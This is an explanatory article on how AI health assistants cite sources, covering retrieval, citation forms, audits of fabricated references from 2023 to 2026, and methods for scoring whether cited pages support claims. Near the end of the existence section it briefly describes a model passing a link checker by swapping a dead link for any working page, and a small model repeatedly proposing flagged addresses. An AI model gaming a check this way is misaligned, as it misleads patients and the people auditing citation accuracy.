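# Source attribution requirements for AI answers to health questions

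## What it means for an AI health answer to cite a source

Source attribution means telling a reader which document or passage supports a statement. Medical writing has long relied on it. A clinical guideline lists its trials, so a doctor who doubts a recommendation can look them up. Health assistants, meaning AI systems that answer health questions, include general chatbots such as ChatGPT, the AI summaries above search results, and specialised medical tools. Many of them now attach links to their answers, but there is much less agreement on what a link should prove.

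Suppose a woman of 67 who has never had a heart attack or a stroke asks a chatbot whether she should take low-dose aspirin every day to prevent a first heart attack. The chatbot says that low-dose aspirin lowers the chance of a non-fatal heart attack, that starting it is an individual decision for people in their sixties with a raised risk of heart disease, and that a coated tablet reduces the risk of serious stomach bleeding. Each claim links to advice from the US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), an expert panel that issues recommendations on preventive care. She takes the answer as a cautious yes. But in its *Final Recommendation Statement* (2022), the USPSTF recommends that people of 60 or older not start aspirin for this purpose.

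### How many people ask

Questions like hers are common. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026, found that 34% use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. A quarter of all adults use them to work out what is causing symptoms, 22% to learn about treatments, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. Use falls with age, from 44% of adults under 30 to 17% of those 65 and over, so the woman in the example belongs to the age group least likely to ask.

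Other surveys found similar shares. West Health (2026), a US health organisation working with the pollster Gallup, put the share at one in four adults in late 2025. In February and March 2026, KFF, a health policy research group, found that 13% of the public had uploaded personal medical information to a chatbot. These people made up 41% of those who use AI for health information, which implies that about a third of the public are users. The surveys used different questions, so some of the apparent growth may come from differences in wording.

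The companies' own counts are larger because they cover the world. In January, OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reported that one in four of the company's more than 800 million regular users asked about healthcare each week, or roughly 200 million people. By July, the number had passed 300 million, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). Microsoft counts over 50 million health questions a day, but *Health Check*, by Tolmachev, Costa-Gomes and Sounderajah, attributes that total to the company's consumer products combined, both the Bing search engine and the Copilot chatbot.

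Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* analysed 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations from July 2025 to June 2026, shared by a panel of US volunteers. Health was the main subject of 10.2% of the conversations, the largest share of any of the 28 subjects listed, and 49% of the volunteers had at least one conversation that touched on it.

### How an answer gets its links

A language model is a very large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well. When someone types a question and the system runs no search, the software splits the question into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The system doesn't open any documents during this process. The guidelines and trials in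 the training data influenced the weights, but the weights contain no index linking a fact to the page it came from.

When a model writes a reference from memory, it generates it the same way as the rest of the sentence, producing an author, a journal and a year that are likely to occur together. Sometimes these belong to a real paper, but otherwise the model has produced a fabricated reference, a citation to a document that does not exist.

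Retrieval changes the order of work. It means fetching documents, from the web or from a fixed collection, before the model writes:

1. The system turns the question into one or more search queries, such as "aspirin first heart attack age 67".
2. A search engine returns candidate documents, and the system keeps a handful of passages.
3. The software pastes those passages, each with a label, into the model's input beside the question.
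4. The model writes its answer token by token, exactly as before, except that the passages now shape the probabilities.

When an AI answer uses search results, its web addresses can come straight from those results, so they usually work. But the model can still write a sentence based entirely on its training and cite a retrieved passage after it. The answer can also be no better than the search. If the query returns old aspirin advice and misses the advice that replaced it, even an accurate summary will be out of date.

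Citation methods also differ in when they add the citation. *C$^2$-Cite* (2026), which proposes one such method, distinguishes two approaches. In the in-generation approach, the model has been instructed or given extra training to write the source label as part of the sentence, which takes a single pass. In the post-hoc approach, the model drafts an answer without citations, and a separate process then traces sources for it by analysing signals inside the model, which takes more computation. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) uses "post-hoc" more broadly, for any method that adds or verifies citations after drafting.

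The broader sense of citing a source includes finding a page that agrees with an answer the system has already written. This differs from tracing because the page, even if excellent, played no part in producing the answer.

Saxena and colleagues compared citing during writing with citing afterwards on four standard datasets. They found a consistent trade-off between coverage (the share of factual statements that carry any citation) and the correctness of the citations. Retrieval was the main driver of quality in both approaches. The woman asking about aspirin can't see these differences, because the same small link appears with either approach.

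### The forms a citation takes

The oldest form of citation is the reference list at the end of an answer. It names documents without tying them to sentences, so a reader who doubts one claim may have to search every item. A link after a sentence shows which source goes with which claim, but it usually opens a whole document, and the Task Force's 2022 aspirin statement fills eight journal pages. Some products instead show a source panel, a strip or side column of pages that the search returned. This is the loosest form, since the panel can include pages that contributed nothing to the answer. A quoted passage ties the answer to its source most closely, because the reader can compare the source's words with the assistant's without leaving the answer.

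Copilot's health answers include single-click links to source material, which appear alongside answer cards written by experts at Harvard Health, according to Gross, Hames and colleagues (2026) in *Introducing Copilot Health*. Each card is a separate text and does not verify anything in the generated answer, though readers can easily mistake it for a citation.

*Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey of 134 papers, sorts attribution methods by whether they rely on the model's parameters or on outside material, by whether the evidence is a document, a paragraph or a sentence, and by citation style, visibility and frequency. The length of the cited evidence probably matters most to a patient, because it determines how long checking takes.

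### Why anyone wants citations

The usual reason for citing sources is to let readers check the answer. In Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024), Kevin Wu and colleagues argue that references let doctors and patients verify what a model has written and guard against fabricated claims. OpenAI also encourages ChatGPT users to verify important information, which is easiest with a good link. People may not follow the links, however. In a small survey by Yun and Bickmore (2025), 12 of 63 people who had used chatbots for health information had cross-checked it.

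Accountability is another reason to cite sources, and it requires a different kind of citation. If the aspirin answer leads to a bleed, investigators will want to know whether the fault lay in the source, the search or the model's writing, and they can't learn that from a page that merely agrees with the answer. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) calls a source corroborative if it confirms the output, and contributive if it is training material that strongly influenced the model to produce that output. The paper lists medical question answering among the uses where both kinds are important.

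Their formal definition shows how much the phrase "cites its sources" leaves open. A scoring function *v* measures how well a source *s*, from some collection *D*, fits a piece of the answer *z*. The pair counts as an attribution when *v*(*z*, *s*) ≥ *α*, where *α* is a chosen cut-off. Somebody therefore has to decide how large a piece of text needs its own source, which collection the sources may come from, what the score measures and where to set the cut-off. A company could set all four very leniently and still truthfully say that its product cites its sources.

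Citations also help people judge how far to trust an answer without checking it. For example, a reader may trust an answer more if it links to a guideline panel than if it links to a supplement shop. AI developers now make some of these judgments before the reader sees an answer. Gross and colleagues write that Copilot favours information from credible health organisations in 50 countries, which Microsoft's clinical team verified using principles from the National Academy of Medicine.

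### The questions a citation may have to answer

These purposes call for different tests:

1. Does the source exist?
2. Does it support the statement? Support holds when a reader of the cited source alone could confirm the whole statement. Worledge and colleagues quote an earlier test for this: for a source P and a statement s, would a person accept the sentence "According to P, s"?
3. Was it the real basis of the answer? A citation is faithful when the model really used the source in forming the statement.
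4. Who wrote it, and what do they stand to gain?
5. How strong is the evidence behind it, and is it current?
6. Does it apply to the person asking?

All three links in the aspirin answer open, so the sources exist. That settles very little.

The sentence about coated tablets links to a real source, the USPSTF's *Aspirin Use to Prevent Cardiovascular Disease and Colorectal Cancer* (2016), but contradicts it. The Task Force wrote that there is no evidence that coated or buffered aspirin reduces the risk of serious gastrointestinal bleeding. This example is invented, but the same error occurs in real AI answers. Wu and colleagues describe a case in which GPT-4, with web search, stated that the criteria for gambling addiction apply equally to all groups and cited a source with the opposite conclusion.

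The sentence calling aspirin an individual decision is better sourced. It links to an *American Family Physician* reprint of the USPSTF's *Aspirin Use for the Primary Prevention of Cardiovascular Disease and Colorectal Cancer* (2016), which supports it almost word for word. The USPSTF is highly reputable, but it replaced this advice in 2022. The old page on its own site has a notice that the recommendation is out of date, but the text of the reprint does not. A conscientious reader could click the link, read the whole reprint, find the sentence confirmed and still come away with the wrong advice.

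She also cannot tell whether the sentence was based on the reprint. The search may have found the reprint and the model summarised it. Or the model may have written the sentence from memory, after training on years of pages that repeated the old advice, and the system found a matching document afterwards. In that case, removing the reprint from the search index would not correct the error.

The opening sentence, on heart attacks, is the hardest to fault. It links to the US Preventive Services Task Force's current statement, *Aspirin Use to Prevent Cardiovascular Disease* (2022). Pooling 11 trials with 134,470 participants, the Task Force found that low-dose aspirin was associated with about 12% lower odds of non-fatal heart attack (odds ratio 0.88, 95% confidence interval 0.80 to 0.96). So the source exists, supports the sentence, has a trustworthy author and reports strong, current evidence.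 But the Task Force also concludes that starting aspirin at 60 or older has no net benefit, because aspirin causes bleeding and that harm grows with age. HealthDay, a medical news service, reported that the same review found about 44% higher odds of major bleeding (odds ratio 1.44). A checker going through the answer one sentence at a time would rightly pass this sentence, but the answer is misleading because it leaves out the source's conclusion about people her age.

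Whether a source applies also depends on facts about the patient that no source contains. The 2022 recommendation covers people without known cardiovascular disease and without a raised risk of bleeding. It advises against *starting* aspirin at 60 or older. For people already taking it, the Task Force suggests considering stopping at around 75. A woman of 67 who has had a heart attack, or who has taken aspirin for ten years, could type nearly the same question and need a different answer. The assistant can't distinguish these cases without asking. The user may also not be the patient. Tolmachev and colleagues found that one in seven Copilot conversations about symptoms and managing conditions was on someone else's behalf.

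## Whether the cited source exists

Existence is the easiest requirement to test, because the checker needs no medical knowledge. A fabricated reference fails the test, but two lesser faults are easy to mistake for fabrication. One is a reference to a real paper that gives the wrong year, co-author or page numbers, though a persistent reader can usually still find the paper. The other is a dead link to a page that has moved or gone offline.

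Auditors need a rule for telling an invented reference from a real one that contains errors. *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (Walters and Wilder, 2023) counted a work as real if both its title and its authors had a match or near-match, and treated a wrong journal name as a mistake in a real reference. Web links need a different rule. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) looked up each dead address in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. The paper called a link stale if the archive had a copy, and otherwise concluded that the address had probably never existed. That conclusion will sometimes be wrong, since the archive doesn't hold every page.

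### How a false reference comes to look real

When a model writes a reference from memory, it can predict the journal's name much more easily than the paper's identifier. Cardiology, for example, has a limited number of journals, and their names appear very often in the training data. Only 2% of the fabricated articles that Walters and Wilder found named a fake journal. But PubMed, the US index of biomedical papers, identifies each entry by a number unrelated to its subject.

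An AI-written reference can name a real paper but list the wrong authors. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 7,581 AI-written references that named a real paper and gave a working identifier. The journal was right in 97% of them and the year in 96%, but the author list was right in 52%. In the incorrect lists, the first author was typically right and the co-authors were made up. This is probably because other papers cite a work as "Smith et al.", so the first author's name appears in training data far more often than the others.

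Familiarity seems to help with whole papers too. In *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, Bernstein, Bol and colleagues (2026) noticed that ChatGPT more often cited well-established papers with distinctive titles correctly, and that it sometimes merged the titles of two similar studies. Topaz and colleagues tested models of several sizes from some developers, and in each case the developer's smallest model produced the fewest verifiable references. These results are consistent with models reproducing what they have seen often in training and filling the gaps with likely text. The models don't seem to be copying fabricated references from published papers. When Topaz and colleagues used 50 passages that journals had printed with a fabricated reference, the models hardly ever reproduced that reference and instead generated new ones.

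Retrieval makes most of this guessing unnecessary, but the model usually still writes out the reference itself. Pastucha, Skarżyński and colleagues (2026), in *Reference Accuracy in Large Language Model Chatbots*, asked three versions each of ChatGPT and Gemini for papers on 25 ear, nose and throat topics and checked all 1,947 references. The two versions with web search did better than the four without, but even the best, ChatGPT-4.1 with search, gave accurate details for only 51% of its references. Many of the wrong author names seemed to come from elsewhere on the same page, so the search had apparently found the right page and the model had copied the wrong part of it.

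The obvious remedy, which Topaz and colleagues also suggest, is to take the full record from the database so that the model doesn't have to fill in any of it. *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* offers tentative evidence that this works. Every tool in the comparison returned fabricated references except OpenEvidence, a specialised medical tool that may draw its citations from existing search systems.

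### The audits from 2023 to 2026

In April 2023, Bhattacharyya, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *High Rates of Fabricated and Inaccurate References in ChatGPT-Generated Medical Content*, had ChatGPT-3.5 write 30 short medical papers. Of the 115 references, 47% did not exist, 46% were real but inaccurate, and 7% were correct. They give a reference error rate of 4% to 48% for journal articles written by people, though an error such as a wrong page number does far less harm than a made-up trial. GPT-4 invented far fewer references. Walters and Wilder put the fabricated share at 55% for GPT-3.5 and 18% for GPT-4, while Chen and Chen (2023), in *Accuracy of Chatbots in Citing Journal Articles*, found 98% and 21%. The two figures for GPT-3.5 are so far apart that topic and wording must matter a great deal.

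An audit that drew wide press coverage in spring 2026 tested older models than its date suggests. Tiller and colleagues (2026) put 50 questions to each of five chatbots in February 2025 and reported the results in *Generative artificial intelligence-driven chatbots and medical misinformation*, in *BMJ Open*. The ChatGPT version was 3.5, according to Hedrih (2026), in *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice*. The questions covered cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Experts rated 49.6% of the 250 answers problematic, meaning they could plausibly steer a lay reader towards ineffective treatment or harm. The researchers worded the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation, which may have inflated the figure, as BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions "somewhat" or "highly" problematic*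 acknowledges.

The same team asked chatbots for lists of ten scientific references. The median list scored 40% for completeness, with the middle half of scores between 20% and 67%. *Half of AI health answers are wrong even though they sound convincing* (AIhub, 2026) reports that no chatbot produced a fully accurate list in 25 attempts. The errors included wrong authors and broken links as well as papers that did not exist, so the 40% score doesn't show how many references were fabricated.

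Bernstein and colleagues counted fabrications in a newer model. In February and March 2026, five medical students each put 70 questions to ChatGPT-5, based on recommendations from the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons. They checked all 2,736 references against PubMed and found that 7.13% were fabricated and 49.34% had no errors. Only 8% of the 350 answers had an entirely correct list. If errors fell at random, fewer than 1% of lists of eight (the median length) would be entirely correct, so the errors evidently cluster in some answers.

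The 7.13% figure includes any real study that PubMed doesn't index, so the true share of invented references may be lower. On the other hand, only one student checked each reference. Web search was available, but nobody recorded when ChatGPT used it, so it is unclear how many references came from memory and how many from search.

Topaz and colleagues removed that uncertainty by testing 26 models without web search, the newest of them from May 2026. Each model had to supply the missing reference in a set of biomedical passages. Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% named a paper that did not exist. For the five models first released in 2026, the share was 35.3%. Both rates are far above the 7% for ChatGPT-5, and the lack of search is probably the main reason. The task may also have been unusually hard, because 50 of the 69 passages had been published with a fabricated reference, and some of these may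 have had no suitable paper to cite.

The results for three of the strongest models show how far finding a paper is from describing it correctly:

| Model | Real paper with a working identifier | Authors correct, among those papers | Every detail correct, among all responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6% | 78.7% | 54.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.8% | 68.4% | 48.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.6% | 28.7% | 19.9% |

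Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, 10.2% of all responses, and declined to give a reference in 52.1% of them. Of the references it did give, 21.3% did not exist. Declining is right when there is no source to offer, but a company could quote either fabrication rate.

*Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, a smaller audit of GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4, found that 28.3% of 300 references on neurocritical care matched no existing publication. None of these audits included models released in late 2026, which will probably do better given the trend since 2023.

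### Whether ordinary use is different

Most of these researchers explicitly asked for references, which patients seldom do. One objection is that the results would look much better if web search were on and the user didn't ask for references.

*Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* tested the tools on cardiology questions and found no fabricated references in lists of up to ten. In longer lists, 17% of ChatGPT-5's references were fabricated, and all the fabrications came after the eleventh item.

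The wording of the request also matters. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined fewer than 3% of the requests from Topaz and colleagues. In *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2*, Uçar, Bostan and colleagues (2026) had each chatbot answer 20 patient questions about rosacea, a skin disease, and then asked for the external sources it had used. Claude gave no specific references for 14 of the 20 questions. ChatGPT-5.2 always listed sources, and in the answers that included fabricated ones, between 18% and 50% of the list was fabricated. Web search was off, so the chatbots had no external sources to disclose, and the question practically invited them to fabricate some.

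Web search doesn't eliminate these failures. Rao and colleagues put 2,177 expert-written questions to three models with web search. In healthcare and medicine, 17.4% of the links from Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not open, compared with 7.1% for GPT-5.1 and 5.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Those figures include both stale and invented links. On a separate set of general research questions, the share of links that had probably never existed ranged from 3% to 13% across ten systems. Google's deep research agent, which runs many searches and writes a long report, had the highest share and averaged 113 links per question. OpenAI's equivalent had a rate of 3.5%, so long reports don't have to have a high rate. For four OpenAI models, every dead link was apparently invented, which suggests that those addresses did not come from search results.

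Another problem in ordinary use is that answers often contain no link, which audits of reference lists can't detect. For *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, Ying, Zeng and colleagues (2026) typed 11 popular searches about a wrist injury into four chatbots in August 2026. Search was on by default, and the researchers did not ask for sources. Perplexity gave links in all 11 answers, Copilot in 5, ChatGPT 5.5 in 1 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in none. The sample is tiny, and most people don't address a chatbot in fragments such as "tfcc tear". Still, a patient who wants a source will sometimes have to ask for one, and the audits describe that situation fairly well.

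### Checking existence by program

A program can test a scholarly reference in four steps:

1. Follow the link or identifier and see whether a document comes back.
2. Search for the title in bibliographic indexes such as PubMed.
3. Confirm that the identifier and the title belong to the same paper.
4. Compare the authors, journal and year with the index record.

Many simple checkers could stop once an identifier returns a document, which would be a mistake because it may not be the document cited. Topaz and colleagues found a reference with the exact title of a cardiovascular study and the PubMed number of an orthodontics paper. Pastucha and colleagues saw identifiers that were wrong only in the last digit and so led to a different article.

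Title matching needs a similarity cut-off, because a model may change a word or drop a comma. Topaz and colleagues used a standard text-comparison function, 2*M*/*T*, where *M* is the number of matching characters and *T* is the total number of characters in both titles. They treated a score of 0.90 or more as a possible match. The Task Force's current aspirin statement, *Aspirin Use to Prevent Cardiovascular Disease*, has a 45-character title. The outdated one adds "and Colorectal Cancer", for 67 characters. The score is 2 × 45 / (45 + 67), or about 0.80, which is below the cut-off. But if both titles ended with "US Preventive Services Task Force Recommendation Statement", the score would rise to just over 0.90, and the outdated statement would count as a possible match for the current one. Topaz and colleagues therefore reviewed every possible match by hand.

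Automatic checkers also flag sources that exist. *HALLMARK* (2026), which offers a benchmark for such checkers, reports that ICLR, a machine learning conference, found a significant false-positive rate when it screened its 2026 submissions with one. With web links, the usual cause is sites that block automated visitors. Rao and colleagues could not classify 10% to 20% of links for this and similar reasons, though most of a sample of those links worked in a real browser.

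Checking links is easy and works well, so developers of health assistants have little excuse for showing patients links that don't open. Rao and colleagues wrote a checker in 83 lines of code and let three models use it while answering 435 questions. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A much smaller model, GPT-5-nano, ran the checker but kept proposing addresses that the checker had flagged. It would be safer for the surrounding software to delete failed links than to rely on the model to do it.

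Confirming that a source exists proves very little, though. Bernstein and colleagues call their 49% an upper bound on reliability, because a flawless reference can still be irrelevant to the claim. Real papers can also contain fabricated references. An audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers, cited in *Hallucination Detector* (2026), found at least one in about 1 of every 277 papers in early 2026, up from 1 in 2,828 in 2023.

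Automatic repair could make a bad citation harder to spot. Rao and colleagues' checker tests only whether a link opens, so a model can pass by replacing a dead link with any working page on the same subject. For example, it could cite any working page about aspirin for the false claim that coated aspirin protects the stomach.

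## Whether the source supports the statement

To find out whether a working link supports the sentence that cites it, someone has to read the linked page, compare it with the sentence and apply a rule for what counts as support.

### What counts as support

Several health audits take their rule from the "According to *P*, *s*" test in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021). A statement *s*, made at time *t*, passes if a generic hearer would affirm "According to *P*, *s*" with a chosen level of confidence, given *t*. The source *P* can be a whole document or a few of its paragraphs.

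Whether a source supports a sentence can depend on when the sentence was written. "The Task Force changed its aspirin advice four years ago" is right in 2026 and wrong a few years later. It can also depend on context. If an assistant writes "They should not start taking it", a checker first has to work out from the preceding text who "they" are. The Task Force's 2022 statement supports the sentence if "they" are people aged 60 or older with no known heart disease, but not if they are people who have had a heart attack.

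The rule doesn't specify how much the generic hearer knows. *MedCite* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) mentions the claim that cardiac injury is common in critical cases of COVID-19. A source for this claim might report only raised levels of troponin, a blood marker of heart damage. A cardiologist would accept that as support, but most patients wouldn't recognise it. Audits that have doctors check the sources may therefore pass statements that a patient could not confirm alone.

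A plain yes or no also hides a lot, so some audits grade each statement. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, use four verdicts, which these examples illustrate:

- Full support: the aspirin answer's opening sentence, on non-fatal heart attacks, matches what the Task Force reported in the linked statement.
- Partial support: Claude Opus 5 wrote that a pregnant woman should hear about taking 81 mg of aspirin daily from 12 weeks to reduce her risk of pre-eclampsia. The guideline passage it quoted covered the dose and the purpose, but not the starting week.
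- No support: GPT-4 with web search recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, an older type. According to Stanford HAI, the cited source covered only the newer biphasic type.
- Contradiction: the sentence on coated aspirin links to a statement in which the Task Force wrote the opposite.

A statement rated as partially supported can still contain a dangerous error. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, use "partial support" even when the rest of the sentence contradicts the source, so a sentence with the right drug and the wrong dose could qualify. *Understanding before verifying* (2026), which deals with citations in scientific papers, is stricter and classes a misreported value as a major error. That rule seems better for health answers, where a single wrong number can cause harm.

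### Scoring a whole answer

Liu and colleagues defined two scores that later audits have adapted. Citation recall measures how much of the answer the citations support:

recall = statements that their citations fully support ÷ statements that need a citation

They treated every statement about the world as needing a citation, however obvious it seems, because a fact that is obvious to one reader may be new to another. Citation precision measures how many of the citations are any use:

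precision = (*F* + *P*) ÷ *N*

Here *N* is the number of citations in the answer, and *F* is the number that fully support their statement. *P* is the number that support only part of their statement, counted only when the statement's citations together support all of it and no single citation does.

Suppose an answer has four sentences and five links. The first sentence has two links that each support half of it. The second has one link that fully supports it and one that is irrelevant. The third has one link, which contradicts it, and the fourth has none. Recall is 50%, because two of the four sentences are fully supported, and precision is 60%, because three of the five links support all or half of their sentence.

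Recall and precision can each mislead without the other. An assistant that attached every page on the web to every sentence would have high recall and very low precision. An assistant that correctly cited one sentence in ten would have perfect precision, even though the other nine had no source.

Liu and colleagues had people score four AI search engines on general questions in early 2023 and found an average recall of 51.5% and precision of 74.5%. Answers that people rated more helpful tended to have less accurate citations. One likely reason is that some systems copied closely from the cited pages, which made the citations accurate but the answers less relevant. A company could therefore raise its support scores by copying from sources, without making its answers more helpful.

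Health audits usually report statement-level support, the share of individual statements that the sources fully support. This measure is close to citation recall. Many audits also report response-level support, the share of answers in which the sources fully support every statement.

### How SourceCheckup works

Having doctors read every source is slow and expensive. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, automated most of the work with a pipeline called SourceCheckup. An earlier preprint, by Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, sets out the method:

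1. GPT-4 writes the questions. It receives a page from the Mayo Clinic's patient site, from UpToDate (a reference work for doctors) or from Reddit's AskDocs forum, and writes a question based on it. A doctor reviewed 100 questions and found that all of them fitted the page and had an answer.
2. The assistant under test gives a short answer with a list of sources.
3. GPT-4 splits the answer into single statements. For example, a sentence giving the rate of an iron disorder in men and in women becomes two statements. A doctor checked 330 statements and found all of them in the original answers, along with six that GPT-4 had missed.
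4. Software downloads each source and reduces it to plain text.
5. GPT-4 compares every statement with every source, so six statements and two sources make 12 pairs. A statement passes if at least one source supports it.
6. Doctors check a sample of GPT-4's verdicts.

The fifth step is looser than citation recall about where links appear. A statement passes if a link anywhere in the answer supports it, a rule the researchers chose because they often couldn't tell which link belonged to which statement. The step is stricter about combining sources, since two sources that each support half of a statement aren't enough for it to pass.

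The 2025 article reports results from running the pipeline on seven models, with 800 questions and about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Between 50% and 90% of answers lacked full support, depending on the model, and some contradicted the sources they cited. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements had no supporting source and nearly half of the answers were not fully supported. GPT-4o came out in 2024 and is now several generations old, so these figures are a poor guide to what a patient would get today.

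### Why so many answers passed

The two GPT-4o figures look odd together. Just over half of the answers were fully supported, but if each statement independently had a 70% chance of support, an answer with ten statements would have only a 2.8% chance (0.7^10) of being fully supported.

Shorter answers explain some of this. In the preprint, GPT-4 with web search averaged about six statements per answer. The table compares the preprint's early 2024 results with the share of answers that would be fully supported if errors were independent, given each model's average answer length.

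| Model | Statements per answer | Statements supported | Answers fully supported, if errors were independent | Answers fully supported, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with web search | 6.2 | 69.4% | 10% | 54.3% |
| GPT-4 | 4.2 | 42.2% | 3% | 22.7% |
| Claude 2.1 | 3.8 | 25.2% | 0.5% | 13.7% |
| Mistral Medium | 3.3 | 21.9% | 0.7% | 12.4% |
| Gemini Pro | 2.6 | 14.3% | 0.7% | 7.6% |

In every row, the observed share is at least five times the share expected if statements were independent. Using the average length exaggerates the gap a little, because very short answers pass easily and raise the true expected share. Even so, the unsupported statements must be concentrated in some answers, leaving others with none.

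One cause is that GPT-4 with web search gave no source in over 20% of its answers, so none of the statements in those answers had support. If the share was exactly 20% and those answers were of ordinary length, about 87% of the statements in the remaining answers were supported. If errors were independent, 33% of all answers would then be fully supported, which is much closer to 54% but still well below it.

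The rest probably comes from the sources and the questions. This system gave only 1.7 working sources per answer, so several statements usually depended on the same page. If that page covered the question well, those statements would tend to pass together. The type of question also mattered. Close to 80% of answers to questions based on Mayo Clinic pages were fully supported, compared with around 30% for questions based on Reddit posts. Wu and colleagues suggest that lay questions range more widely, often need several sources and sometimes start from a false premise.

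The 30% average therefore describes hardly anyone's experience. Answers to textbook questions often have every statement supported, while answers to people's own messy questions are much more likely to contain unsupported statements. Because unsupported statements tend to cluster in the same answers, spot checks are also more useful. If the first link a reader opens doesn't support its sentence, they have good reason to doubt the rest of the answer.

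Response-level support has a weakness as a target, because a developer can raise it just by shortening answers. Removing the sentence on coated tablets would improve both the aspirin answer and its score, but the answer would also score well if it left out bleeding entirely.

### Other measurements, and newer models

MedCite is a method for adding citations and scoring them. Wang and colleagues tested it with three models, of which GPT-4o was the strongest, on two standard sets of biomedical questions. When GPT-4o cited documents from an initial search as it wrote, citation recall on the BioASQ question set was 53.9%. Adding a second search, run separately for each finished statement, raised recall to 84.9% and precision to 83.9%. The model was the same in both cases, so audit results depend heavily on the software around the model.

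The second search also worked best when it began with exact keywords. For a claim about chlorotoxin, a search by meaning returned a paper on calitoxin, a different toxin. This kind of mistake is hard for a lay reader to notice because the page covers a similar topic.

Ma, Chu and Fuhr (2026) also used BioASQ questions in *VERICITE* and got far worse results. They had four models answer 500 questions from PubMed abstracts and checked whether each citation supported its sentence. With three or five abstracts per question, only 27% to 41% of the citations did, and the share fell further as the number of abstracts grew. Giving the models the documents that experts had marked as correct improved the answers but hardly improved the citations. Poor search results therefore can't be the main cause of the unsupported citations, and the models must often attach the wrong abstract to a sentence or add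 claims that the abstract doesn't contain.

The large gap between the MedCite and VERICITE results has several possible explanations. MedCite's precision score gives full credit to a citation that supports only part of a statement. VERICITE relies on abstracts, so a statement that only the full paper supports would fail. The two projects also used different kinds of automatic judge, which may matter most.

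Newer models do better in some respects. In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested 14 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 222 questions about four heart and diabetes guidelines. Each model had to attach a quoted passage to every claim. Added together, the counts come to 7,049 claims with a usable quotation, and the verdicts were:

- full support for 55%
- partial support for 43%
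- no support for just under 2%
- contradiction for two claims

The rate of full support ranged from 34% for Kimi K3 to 79% for GPT-5 mini. The test was demanding because the judge saw only the quoted words. When a judge model searched everything Claude Opus 5 had read, the supported share of Claude's claims rose from 37% to 85%. A support score therefore means little unless it is reported with the amount of source text the judge could check, whether a sentence, a section or a whole guideline.

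About 87% of the shortfalls were additions, where the quotation supported only some of the model's points. In another 9%, the model had strengthened a recommendation, for example from "should" to "must", and in 4% it had widened the group of people concerned. These last two errors are worrying for patients. The woman of 67, for example, could be misled if advice meant for people in their fifties were applied to all adults.

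In *Comparison of ChatGPT-Generated Patient Information on Testicular Cancer Across Two Assessment Periods*, Ekenci and Altan (2026) put the same 61 questions to ChatGPT-4o in December 2024 and to ChatGPT-5.6 Luna in August 2026, and asked for references after each answer. Two urologists compared each source with the claims attached to it. In 2024, 80.1% of sources fully supported their claims, compared with 86.4% in 2026, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Six of the 2026 sources (2.6%) did not support their claims at all.

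Those percentages look much better than SourceCheckup's, but they measure something different. The urologists scored sources, which is close to measuring citation precision, so a statement with no source did not count against the chatbot. The questions also followed the topics of an official patient leaflet, and in the preprint, answers to that kind of question were the easiest to support.

*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reports the same weakness in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. Across 3,611 health questions, the cited pages supported the summaries' statements poorly, and the support weakened as the questions became more complex, even though the summaries cited 8.5 sources on average.

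### Whether a language model can judge support

Most of these figures come from using one language model to check another's output, which is a concern because both could make the same mistakes.

For SourceCheckup, three doctors labelled 284 pairs of statements and sources. GPT-4 agreed with their majority verdict in 88.0% of cases, while the doctors agreed with one another in 85.2%. Wu and colleagues conclude from these preprint figures that the model performs as well as experts. But a majority verdict varies less than any one doctor's opinion, so it is easier to agree with. GPT-4 agreed with the individual doctors in 85%, 88% and 81% of cases, an average of 84.7%. That makes it about as reliable as a fourth doctor, which is still a good result.

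The team also tested whether GPT-4 favours its own writing and found no sign of this, as its agreement with doctors was 89% on answers written by Claude 2.1. Doctors also reviewed 110 statements that GPT-4 had marked as unsupported and confirmed that 105 of them were. The headline figure of 30% is therefore unlikely to result from GPT-4 being too strict. This check doesn't cover unsupported statements that GPT-4 wrongly marked as supported.

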